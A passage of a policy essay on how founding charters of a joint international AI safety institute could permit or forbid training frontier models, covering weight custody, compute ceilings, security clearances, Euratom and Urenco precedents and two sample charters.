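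Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Bloomberg also reported that the American government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

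On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Developers could again give the institute models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters account of the Telegraph report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days matches the time between the two press reports. The interruption probably lasted longer for Mythos 5.1.

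The companies were cooperating voluntarily, so the White House apparently only had to ask them to cut off the institute's access. The reversal restored that access but gave the institute no right to keep it. A treaty that included the United States could help, because the United States could promise not to obstruct testing, or at least to give notice and reasons if it did.

The dispute only partly supports moving into development. If the institute had owned a frontier model, its researchers could have continued experiments that work with any advanced model, but they could not have used it to find flaws in Opus 5.5 before the public got access. A law requiring developers to submit their models would help more with such pre-release testing than a data centre would.

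### Who controls the weights

A company that gives the institute access to a model through an API can cut off that access in minutes. If the company puts a copy of the weights on the institute's own machines, the institute can keep testing until the contract ends, and the company has to trust it to delete the copy afterwards. Nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it, though its licence may still restrict what they do with it.

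If an institute trains its own model, control depends less on who legally owns the weights (the numbers that make up the model) than on who can copy them. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. A member that leaves a joint project could therefore take a copy of the entire model, even though it can't take its share of the data centre. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips than training it, so the departing member could use its copy straight away.

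The members could encrypt the weights and split the key so that, for example, seven of ten governments had to take part to open the file. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related idea in which several parties must approve a risky training run before it can start. These methods give less protection once the model is running, because the chips have to use the decrypted weights, and the data centre's operator may be able to reach them. Protecting the weights from theft is a separate problem that depends largely on security rules for staff and buildings.

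### Conditions that companies and governments attach

An institute might want to train its own model partly on a better model's answers. This method, called distillation, costs much less than training on raw data alone. OpenAI's terms of use have long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar rule. An institute could argue that a research model it never releases doesn't compete with anyone, but either company could end the institute's access without waiting for a court to decide.

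The companies' restriction matters because a testing institute collects an unusual amount of output, including answers from models that are not yet public. Founders who want to keep development possible should negotiate an exception for safety research in each access agreement. Those who want to prevent it could write the same restriction into the charter, which would extend it to output from companies that had not asked for it. Some open models do not have this restriction. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that expressly permits distillation.

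Chips can come with conditions too. In November 2025 the American government allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. An export licence can also restrict who uses the chips and whether the buyer may move or resell them. If an institute had members that the United States distrusted, such a licence could in effect prevent those members' researchers from logging in.

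Close allies usually face fewer restrictions, but this can change quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many places. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the gigafactories will still depend on American chips. A joint institute could ask any member that supplies chips to promise a year's notice before refusing or tightening a licence.

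### Clauses that keep development open or closed

| Clause | To keep development possible | To rule development out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title to hardware | The institute may own and lease compute, and it owns any model it trains | A ministry or university owns the machines and lends them only for testing and small-scale research |
| Use restrictions | Machines may serve any of the institute's functions, including training | No frontier training on any machine, whether the institute owns, rents or borrows it |
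| Votes on allocation | The director assigns time, and a simple majority approves large jobs | Any job above a set size needs every member's consent |
| Ceiling on training runs | None, or one that a majority can raise | A low ceiling that only a unanimous vote can raise |
| Disposal on dissolution | Machines and weights pass to a successor | The institute deletes the weights and passes the machines to bodies bound by the same restrictions |

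A use restriction with the word "primarily" in it leaves room for other uses. EuroHPC's AI machines are "primarily" for developing and testing AI, and for some related scientific work. If a safety institute's charter reserved its machines "primarily for testing", the institute could still spend 40% of their computing time on training. With the 10,000 chips in the example, the same training run would take 225 days instead of 90.

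Each gigafactory will have a public body, made up of the Commission and the countries that fund the site, which must approve any significant change in the site's "strategic purpose". When EuroHPC's board makes decisions about that body, each country's vote depends on how much money it has committed, and a decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members. If the EU holds half the votes, as it does in the board's other gigafactory decisions, a country that provides more than half of the national money would have over a quarter of the votes, enough to block a change. In a safety institute, the same rule would help a large contributor block a move into building models, but would give a small contributor little power to do so.

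A ceiling on the compute used in a training run is easier to check than a rule about purposes, because the computers can log every job, but it is hard to choose the number. By Epoch AI's figures, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and about 30 were likely by the start of 2027. An institute with a fixed ceiling of 10^26 would therefore have been at the frontier in early 2025 but would be well behind it now. The models it could train under that ceiling would still keep improving. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a run of 10^26 operations in late 2028 could match one of 10^27 today.

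The right type of ceiling depends on what the founders fear. If they mainly fear that companies will see the institute as a competitor, they could set the ceiling at 1% of the computation used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the reference, that would be 5 × 10^24 operations, or about 1,600 of the chips in the example running for 90 days. The ceiling would rise with the frontier but always keep the institute far behind it. Because companies now rarely publish how much computation they use, the charter would have to name someone to estimate it. If the founders fear dangerous models as such, a rising ceiling is the wrong choice. They should instead set a specific number of operations that falls every year unless the members vote to keep it.

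The charter also has to define what counts towards the ceiling. Otherwise, an institute could count only the training it adds to an open model, or split one large run into several small ones. California's frontier AI law counts the original training together with later fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. A strict charter could combine these approaches by counting all the training behind a model, whoever did it, but exempting the light retraining that testers do.

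A limit on training is better than a limit on total compute, since good tests may need a lot of compute. It may also be possible to separate testing from training physically. Sastry and colleagues describe limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Testers can run many copies of a model on small, separate groups of chips, while training a frontier model normally needs thousands of chips in constant contact. An institute could therefore buy plenty of chips but leave out most of the fast connections between groups. Members would notice if it later ordered the missing equipment, though better methods of training across slow connections would weaken this protection.

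The charter's rules for dissolving the institute need to cover model weights separately from the computers. The members can sell the chips and divide the money, and inspectors can see where the chips went. But nobody can prove that a deleted model has no surviving copy, so a charter that requires deletion should also limit the number of copies from the day training begins and require a record of who holds each one.

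## Security clearances and classified work

Even if an institute encrypts its frontier model's weights, it has to decide whom to trust with them. Governments decide whom to trust with classified information by granting security clearances, which usually cover information up to a certain level, such as "secret". A person with a clearance normally also has to need the particular information for their job.

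A joint institute would have no police or intelligence service, so it couldn't investigate its own applicants. It would have to rely on its members' governments to do this, and each government would have to trust foreign officials to protect its secrets.

### Who vets the staff

Six countries faced this problem when they founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. Under the Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958), vetting for Euratom's own staff worked like this:

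1. Euratom's Security Bureau sent the applicant's details, including ten years of addresses and activities, to the country of which the applicant was a citizen.
2. That country investigated under its own rules, with help from any other member where the applicant had lived or had connections.
3. It sent the bureau an opinion. The bureau had to refuse a clearance if the opinion was unfavourable, and could still refuse for a serious reason if it was favourable.
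4. Once the bureau granted a clearance, every member had to recognise it.

Common recognition of security clearances saves a lot of negotiation, since ten countries would otherwise need 45 bilateral agreements. But it also means that careless vetting by one member puts every member's shared secrets at risk.

Some arrangements are stricter. Under a 1964 agreement on sharing atomic information within NATO, reproduced in the Tractatenblad, only cleared citizens of member states may see the information, and a clearance alone doesn't give them a right to it. An AI institute with this rule couldn't put an outstanding Brazilian researcher on secret work unless Brazil was a member.

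### How one member can keep material out

Governments that share secrets usually insist on originator control, the rule that whoever supplied classified information decides who else may see it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands accepted a broad version of this rule when they began sharing designs for uranium centrifuges in March 1970. Their *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Tractatenblad, 1970) barred each government from passing the information to anyone, or using it for anything except research, without the supplying government's consent.

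In a larger organisation, this rule can keep material out even if no member vetoes it. Suppose an AI institute has ten members and its charter entitles all of them to full test results. One member, the United States, has a classified set of questions for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It has agreements to share secrets with eight of the other members but not with the ninth. Because the ninth would be entitled to detailed results, which would reveal something about the questions, the United States withholds the questions and all ten members have to rely on a worse test.

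The charter could let the institute give full results to members with security clearance and summaries to the rest. A member without clearance would then be helping to pay for results it couldn't see in full, and might reasonably ask to contribute less.

Classification can also carry over from one piece of work to the next. Under Euratom's 1958 regulation, documents about research that drew on a classified document carried the same security grade as the original. If an AI institute had a similar rule and trained a model on one member's classified data, that member could claim control over who worked with the finished model. Founders who want to keep development possible should keep classified material out of training or get the supplier's written consent beforehand.

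### Three levels of secrecy

| | Fully open | Open with a closed unit | Closed throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precedent | CERN, which has to publish its results | Euratom | The centrifuge project behind the company Urenco |
| Members | Any state the others accept | Any state the others accept, but some may not see secret work | States that trust one another's vetting |
| Staff | From anywhere | Cleared staff in the unit, anyone elsewhere | Cleared staff in nearly all technical jobs |
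| Models it can hold | Open models and small ones of its own | Borrowed frontier models, inside the unit | Its own frontier models |
| Main obstacle to development | The duty to publish, and weak protection against theft | The unit has to grow much larger | Money and compute |

A duty to publish can prevent an institute from building models even if its charter never mentions development. A model's weights are arguably a result of the research that produced them, so an institute that had to publish all its results might have to release any frontier model it trained. Members unwilling to release such a model would then have to avoid training it. But if most members liked the idea of a free public model, the same duty would encourage them to build one.

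A fully open institute would also struggle to protect weights from a foreign intelligence service. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that developers may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. For a joint institute, that help would probably come mainly from the host country, whose security services would want a say in who worked there. The Euratom treaty, for example, required each Euratom installation to follow the security rules of its host country.

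Working openly makes it easier for a testing body to hire, lets outside scientists check its results, and allows states to join without first persuading an intelligence agency. It also doesn't reduce safety if the institute works only with models that anyone can download. But open work can produce results that a government wants to keep secret.

### When open research becomes secret

Euratom's founding treaty has *Security provisions* that cover information from Euratom's own research whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of at least one member. If the Commission, Euratom's executive, thinks disclosing a result could cause such harm, it gives the result a provisional security grade and immediately tells the members, who must protect it too. Each member then has three months to say whether it wants to keep, change or drop the grade. The highest grade that any member requests applies,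 and only a unanimous Council can change it afterwards.

One government could therefore classify a result over the objections of the other five, and all six had to agree to release it. If a country had an invention classified for defence reasons, the treaty required that country to handle any compensation for the patent applicant.

AI companies had no comparable procedure when their research became sensitive in 2026. In July, Anthropic researchers published new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that neither attack affected any system in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told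 the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects secrets for the American government, wants more control over AI-powered cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. It says the NSA was considering requiring American clearances for sensitive work in this field and demanding a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow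 down AI*, confirms that the government asked for a pause but finds it unclear whether every company agreed.

The government argues that publication would help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak cryptography. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly accepted that the government should decide who sees such findings. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research.

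Both arguments seem partly right. Secrecy can give organisations time to make repairs, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own affected cryptography in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are correct and Chinese researchers look in the same places, they could find the weaknesses before many organisations finish repairs.

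The dispute is especially awkward for an institute with international staff. Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A joint institute could make a similar discovery by testing a model's hacking skills, without training anything. Under a rule like Euratom's, it would have to tell all its members at once, which the United States would probably resist. Without a rule, the government best able to pressure the institute's host or its chip suppliers would probably get its way.

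Founders could let the director restrict a dangerous finding immediately for up to 90 days, or longer if two-thirds of the members agree. The researchers who made the finding could keep access to it if they followed the security rules. A member that wanted longer secrecy could pay for the delay, as under Euratom's patent rule. National classification laws might still override these terms, so the host country would have to promise in the founding treaty not to apply those laws to the institute's results.

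### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

The centrifuge project was restricted from the start. On the day they signed the interim security agreement, the three governments also signed the Treaty of Almelo, in which they agreed to enrich uranium together. The enrichment company Urenco grew out of this treaty. The treaty (UK government, *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*, 1971) set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee had to agree unanimously before any centrifuge technology could leave the three countries.

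Under the treaty, a government that brought in classified information kept control of its classification level, while the committee set the rules for classifying the results of joint work. Each country applied its own security measures, subject to agreed minimum standards. Visitors from the other countries needed a security clearance from their own country and written accreditation sent in advance. If classified information leaked, only the country where the leak happened could investigate and prosecute.

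Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got past these rules through a contractor. From 1972 to 1975 he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about 16 days at the Almelo site helping to translate German centrifuge designs, reportedly without the required clearance. According to a document in the Dutch government's official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, FDO photographer Frits Veerman later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The document also reports that the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found Veerman's employer had not given the real reason for dismissing him.

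FDO moved Khan to other work in October 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December. He went on to run Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Dutch government was slow to admit how much Khan had taken. A working group of officials investigated in 1979, but parliament received only an edited version of its report in 1980. According to *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, published by Kernenergie in Nederland, an online history of Dutch nuclear power, the edited version found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, though it considered a leak to Pakistan through him plausible. The secret version stated that he had been able to copy an advanced centrifuge design called the 4M. Kernenergie in Nederland traces the centrifuges later found in Iran and Libya to that design.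 The ministries published the 1979 report in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

The prosecution failed too. Dutch prosecutors announced an investigation in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they could not get Khan extradited. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of a procedural error. Britain and West Germany had shared their secrets with the Netherlands but had no power to prosecute the case themselves.

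The treaty required the country where a leak occurred to tell its partners "without delay". In Hansard (1980), the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that the Dutch report examined how far officials had understood what Khan was doing, but that she couldn't discuss its findings because Britain had received it in confidence. Originator control kept the British parliament from learning how a partner had lost secrets from a project that Britain partly owned.

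The partners' response was fairly modest. The Joint Committee agreed in June 1979 to review security procedures, and Hansard (1979) records a minister's assurance that "appropriate follow-up action" had been taken. When the French company Areva joined Urenco in a centrifuge-making venture in 2005, the governments negotiated a new four-country agreement to cover it (Tractatenblad, 2005). The UK government's copy of that agreement makes a national agency in each country responsible for enforcing a common security policy, much as in 1970. The venture supplies centrifuges to enrichment plants as "black boxes", so a plant's operator can run the machines without receiving the designs.

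AI institutes could copy the black-box arrangement by letting members query a joint model while giving only a small cleared team access to its weights. Their inspection rules should be stronger than the treaty's. The Joint Committee could call for reports from the national agencies, whereas Euratom's Security Bureau could take part in checks on its members' security. An AI institute would need at least the Bureau's power to take part in checks, and those checks would have to cover contractors. Pakistan needed years to turn Khan's knowledge into a working plant, but someone with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model the same day.

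### How inspectors and testers keep secrets

A body can also protect secrets by limiting what it collects. The IAEA employs people from rival countries and inspects commercially valuable plants, but it does not depend on clearances issued by its members to decide who may read a file. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Under the 1971 model safeguards agreement, the agency may share a country's detailed information only with the Board and with staff who need it, and it may publish summaries only if the country agrees. Countries can refuse particular inspectors and can keep especially sensitive plant designs on their own premises, where inspectors come to read them.

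This system suits information that the agency needs to check but not own. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it handed over bomb designs that had come from Khan's network. In January 2004, the IAEA sealed them and let the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, fly them out. The agency has had less success keeping its confidential reports to the Board secret, and journalists often obtain those on Iran within hours.

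A testing institute could work in much the same way by examining a company's most sensitive models on the company's premises, but one that trained its own frontier model couldn't, because it would have to hold the most valuable secret itself.

The existing AI institutes mostly use basic vetting and leave the most secret work to other agencies. In job advertisements from 2024 and 2025, the British institute required checks on identity, employment history and criminal records. It strongly preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires three years' residence in Britain, and said some posts needed a higher clearance. But it also encouraged people who didn't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules to apply.

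In the United States, the centre at NIST leads unclassified evaluations, while the NSA, according to VandeHei, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models. This division lets the centre stay fairly open, but may leave it unable to see some of the most important results. If the centre were asked to build a frontier model, the NSA would probably want the project run under NSA rules.

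### Choosing members who already share secrets

Founding the institute with countries that already exchange intelligence could avoid many of these problems. Forethought chose five of the nine founders of its proposed AGI project, including the United States and Britain, partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights.

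Existing intelligence ties would save time, but they don't guarantee access. Britain has been one of America's closest intelligence partners since the 1940s, but in September 2026 the White House still asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. The other four founders in Forethought's plan would need new security arrangements, and possibly new laws. Japan, for example, had no general clearance system for economic secrets until May 2025.

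If members were chosen this way, countries outside the group would see the institute as a private club, and some might start a rival institute or refuse to trust this one's test results. Adding them later would be difficult, because existing members would have to agree to let each newcomer see their old secrets. A founding group that wants both wide membership and the option of developing models would do better to set up a closed unit at the start, even one with only a few staff.

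### What it costs to close an open institute

Suppose an open institute has 200 technical staff, 40 of them from countries that aren't members. If it decides to train a frontier model and applies NATO's citizenship rule to the whole staff, those 40 are immediately excluded from secret work. If a tenth of the others fail or refuse vetting, it loses another 16. The total of 56 is more than a quarter of the staff, and may include some of the people the institute most needs. The rest would have to wait for clearance, and American top-secret clearances took about eight months on average in 2024.

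The institute would also have to secure its buildings. Euratom's regulation required controlled entry, escorts for visitors, inspections after working hours and a register of everyone who had read a secret document. Top-secret papers also needed guards, alarms and cabinets with triple combination locks. These measures would cost little compared with a frontier training run. Separating the institute's computer networks would be harder, especially if outside researchers had been using the same machines. A data centre in a shared university building might have to move.

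Renegotiating with members could take longest. The centrifuge partners signed an interim security agreement first so that they could exchange secrets while their parliaments considered the main treaty. The interim agreement was meant to last twelve months, but the main treaty took more than sixteen to enter into force. Information exchanged under the interim agreement was to stay protected after the agreement expired. An institute changing its security regime would need a similar interim agreement. Every member without a clearance system would have to create one, accept less access or leave.

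Founders can reduce these burdens by vetting everyone to a basic standard, choosing a site with room for a secure building and attaching a security agreement to the charter. Founders who want to prevent development could instead forbid the institute to hold classified material and require it to publish all its research. Its tests would then be worse, because governments would withhold their secret knowledge about weapons and companies would be much less willing to lend unreleased models. A ban on training frontier models would also protect against development but do less harm to testing, because the institute could still keep the secrets that good testing requires.

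## Two sample charters compared, and the arguments for each

Suppose ten democracies set up a joint AI safety institute. Each has one vote and pays €10 million a year, and one of them, the host, also provides the site. The table summarises two illustrative charters they could sign. The open charter lets the institute move into training frontier models later, and the closed charter tries to rule that out.

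| Provision | Open charter | Closed charter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate clause | The institute tests AI models, researches their safety and may train models of any capability for that research. Releasing one takes eight votes. | The institute tests AI models and researches their safety. It may not train a frontier model, or fund, staff or house such training, for any purpose. |
| Amendment procedure | Seven members can amend any clause, and a member that objects can leave. | All ten must ratify a change to the ban or to this rule. Seven can change anything else. |
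| Legal form | A treaty organisation in which six members can start an optional programme that the others need not join or pay for | A treaty organisation without optional programmes |
| Ownership of computers and models | The institute can own and lease compute and owns any model it trains. Decrypting the weights takes keys from seven members. | A university in the host country owns the machines and lends them for testing and small training runs, below a ceiling that only all ten members can raise. |
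| Security-clearance rules | Everyone passes basic vetting, and a closed unit can hold secret models, including the institute's own. | Everyone passes basic vetting, and a closed unit holds borrowed models, which the institute must return or delete if it starts frontier training. |

### Three attempts to build a frontier model

| Who wants the model | Under the open charter | Under the closed charter |
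| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven members, for safety research | They can start at once, but the other three can block a release | The mandate clause stops them |
| All ten members | They can start at once | The mandate clause stops them until all ten ratify an amendment |
| The host alone | The legal form stops it, because it is five votes short of an optional programme | The mandate clause stops it, but it may be able to take back the machines |

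Under the open charter, the seven members' main problem is money. If the model costs €1 billion, each of them owes about €143 million, more than fourteen times its yearly contribution to the institute. The other three members pay nothing and can't stop the training, but they still bear some of the risk, because companies might lend the institute fewer models.

Under the closed charter, the seven members can't amend the ban without the other three. They could argue that their planned model falls short of the frontier, but a large enough training run would still reach the charter's limit on machines. They could instead found a separate laboratory, because the charter binds the institute but not its members' other projects. The laboratory couldn't use the institute's staff, computers or borrowed models, and the seven would have to keep paying for the institute.

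Seven European governments and the European Commission have just chosen to create a new laboratory for work on frontier AI models, although France and the EU already belong to the international network of AI safety institutes and Germany has an institute of its own. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit with time on public computers and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion.

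If all ten members of the imaginary institute want to build a model, the closed charter mainly delays them. CERN's unanimous amendment took three years, and at the institute a single hostile parliament could hold up the other nine countries.

The ten governments could also agree to ignore the ban. No member would complain, and unless the charter named a court, nobody inside the institute could make them stop. The companies could still object if their access agreements repeated the rule about returning or deleting borrowed models. In that case, those contracts probably protect the ban better than the amendment rule does. The duty to return the models should begin when the institute starts a frontier training run. If it began only when the members formally lifted the ban, they could avoid it by leaving the ban in place and ignoring it.

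The host's attempt is harder to judge because the host controls the territory. Under the open charter, it could pass a law taking over the institute's data centre. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how the United States treated its partners in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue "full cooperation" after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946, after the project had succeeded, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology. Britain had to recreate it alone at great expense.

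A ratified treaty would have given Britain more protection, but not much. Bostrom explains that in American law a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other countries have no remedy in American courts. Property owners have a stronger claim because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes their property, which is a reason for an institute with an American host to own its machines. But compensation can come very late. The US Army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not award them compensation until 1980.

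Physical precautions might work better. A host that seized the data centre would get the chips, but it would need keys from six other members to open an encrypted model, unless the model was already running. Bostrom suggests letting a group of members disable the hardware remotely and spreading data centres across several countries, though spreading them out would make it harder to train one very large model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) would instead choose a neutral host such as Singapore for the single world laboratory they propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

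The closed charter stops the institute from owning its machines, but this creates a weakness. A university in the host country owns them and lends them to the institute, so the host may only have to end the loan to take them. The machines would be far too few for a frontier run, though, and the host could get more by building its own data centre, which neither charter forbids. The host would be more tempted by the companies' models in the closed unit than by the machines.

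### Reasons to keep the option

Keeping the option to build a frontier model is useful to founders who don't know whether the institute will ever need one. If they knew, they could authorise or ban one now. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Which charter is better depends on how likely the institute is to need its own model, and on how much cooperation companies would withhold from an institute that might start building models. As a made-up example, suppose that testing with the companies' full cooperation is worth 100 points a year, and that companies withhold 10% of this value under the open charter. The institute would then lose 50 points over five years. Suppose also that if it turns out to need a model, the open charter lets it start two years sooner, and that each of those years is worth 100 points. The open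 charter is then better if the chance of needing a model is above 25% (50 ÷ 200). If companies withheld 30% instead, the chance would have to be above 75%.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so the calculation can't settle the question. It also assumes that the members would decide to build only when they should. Under the open charter, six members could start a programme because they wanted a national AI industry, or because everyone else seemed to be doing it. If members are likely to misuse the option to build, having it can do more harm than good. Seven votes could add a ban later, but that might not fully reverse a mistake, because the weights of any model the institute had trained might survive.

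Supporters of an open charter also worry that AI could become much more dangerous within a few months. Governments might then want a public laboratory quickly, and treaties take years. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a convention that would begin once AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure that the enforcement and technical details would work. But if governments had only a month, an institute already permitted to train models would be more useful than one that first needed ten ratifications.

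Other steps may take longer than getting permission, though. EFAI plans to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, within seven months of its launch, so governments can apparently set up a new laboratory fairly fast when they don't wait for a treaty. Reaching the frontier will be harder. *Frontier AI Initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites Epoch AI estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's initial funding is only just above that level, and would fall well short if it had to last five years. The imaginary institute has €100 million a year. In an emergency, governments would probably hire or take over a company that already had the chips and engineers, so the institute's charter would matter much less than its supporters expect.

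Hausenloy and colleagues also want public control of training because AI systems can improve rapidly while they train. Checking a finished model may be too late, so overseers need the power to abort a run. An institute could get most of that power without building anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would audit all development above a compute threshold. The audits would cover the models, the developer's information security and its management, and the institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The paper accepts that present tests can't show that a model is safe. Training its own model would let an institute run more experiments, but it would still have to judge that model with the same imperfect tests.

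### Reasons to rule it out

The main argument for a closed charter is that it makes the institute's promise not to build models credible, because breaking that promise would be difficult or expensive. Under the open charter, a director can assure a company that the institute will never compete with it, but six members can start a programme that does. Under the closed charter, all ten countries would have to change their minds, and the company could demand its models back if they did. Governments outside the institute might also be more willing to let its inspectors into their data centres if the institute couldn't use what it learned to build a rival model.

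The British institute fits this argument poorly, because companies voluntarily share their models with it even though ministers could order it to build its own. Its modest budget probably reassures the companies more than any legal text could. A ban might therefore add little until an institute could get enough compute to train a frontier model, but it could matter a lot then.

A ban would also address only part of the companies' worry. Researchers at an institute that only tests models could still copy one, as Ho and colleagues feared, and take a job with a competitor. The closed charter removes the institute's own reason to misuse what it learns, but companies would still need security rules and contracts to protect themselves from individual researchers.

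Founders might also worry that members would use "safety research" as a respectable name for joining the race to build powerful AI. EFAI's backers, for example, want Europe to rely less on American and Chinese providers. That is a legitimate aim, but under the open charter, members who share it could describe their project as safety research and get the institute's name and staff for it. The three unwilling members could then stop the release but not the training. Bostrom makes the related point that founding a joint project does not by itself close the companies' projects or stop countries from starting their own.

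Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint project could calm a race. If a neutral coalition had advanced AI, falling behind would matter less to individual countries, and power would be less concentrated among the competitors. They call this speculative, but it seems plausible for countries that belong to the coalition or trust it. A rival excluded by the ten members would be more likely to see the project as a new competitor backed by ten governments.

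The diffusion objection is that even careful safety work can produce knowledge that makes dangerous AI easier to build, and that this knowledge can spread. Hausenloy and colleagues raise this problem against their own laboratory. Its researchers might look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller neural networks, in order to depend less on networks that nobody understands. If the method became public, a company could apply it to the largest networks and get a much more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with countries that had signed the treaty.

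One difficulty with the objection is that it also applies to small experiments. Research with small training runs (step 2 on the ladder), which both sample charters allow, could produce a method for getting more out of a small network. The closed charter would reduce the risk from the model itself, because the institute would have no frontier weights to lose, but it would do less to limit the spread of ideas.

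Ho and colleagues suggest that experts with access to an advanced model could also use it for protection, by studying coming threats early, repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure and detecting disinformation campaigns. They warn that the systems best suited to this work would also be exceptionally dangerous if misused. Ho and colleagues would publish findings that matter for safety and license other valuable inventions cheaply to member states. That rule is sensible when the two are easy to tell apart, but the method for shrinking networks would be both a safety finding and a valuable invention. Forethought would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting, but it isn't sure this is technically possible.

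Of these arguments for a closed charter, the one about diffusion seems to me to depend least on how the companies react. But it supports careful publication rules at least as strongly as it supports a ban on large training runs.

### Where each camp would put the institute

Hausenloy and colleagues propose the most centralised system, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its member states would require cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to refuse any job above a set limit. They would later control the supply of AI chips as well. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations. The largest award on Isambard-AI now provides twice that, so the limit would cover some university research.

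MAGIC would begin with experiments on models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. It would first try to match those models' abilities with designs that researchers could prove safe, then slowly expand them. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. This plan puts MAGIC at step 3, training frontier-scale models, and it might move to step 4 when member states deployed the results. Hausenloy and colleagues think a separate auditing body could work alongside MAGIC, so a testing institute could also stay at step 1.

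The MAGIC proposal doesn't discuss how to persuade governments to accept the worldwide ban, which is a large omission because MAGIC depends on that ban. Safer designs would probably be slower to develop and less capable at first, so customers would choose a competitor's stronger models if the law let them. The open charter alone would not create MAGIC, because it permits the institute to build models but doesn't oblige anyone else to stop.

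Scholefield and colleagues found several similar plans. One would make a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the only developer allowed above 10^23 operations and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Grok 4 used about twenty times that upper limit in 2025, so governments would now have to undo past development to enforce it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose keeps the institutes at step 1 but gives them far more power than any institute has today.

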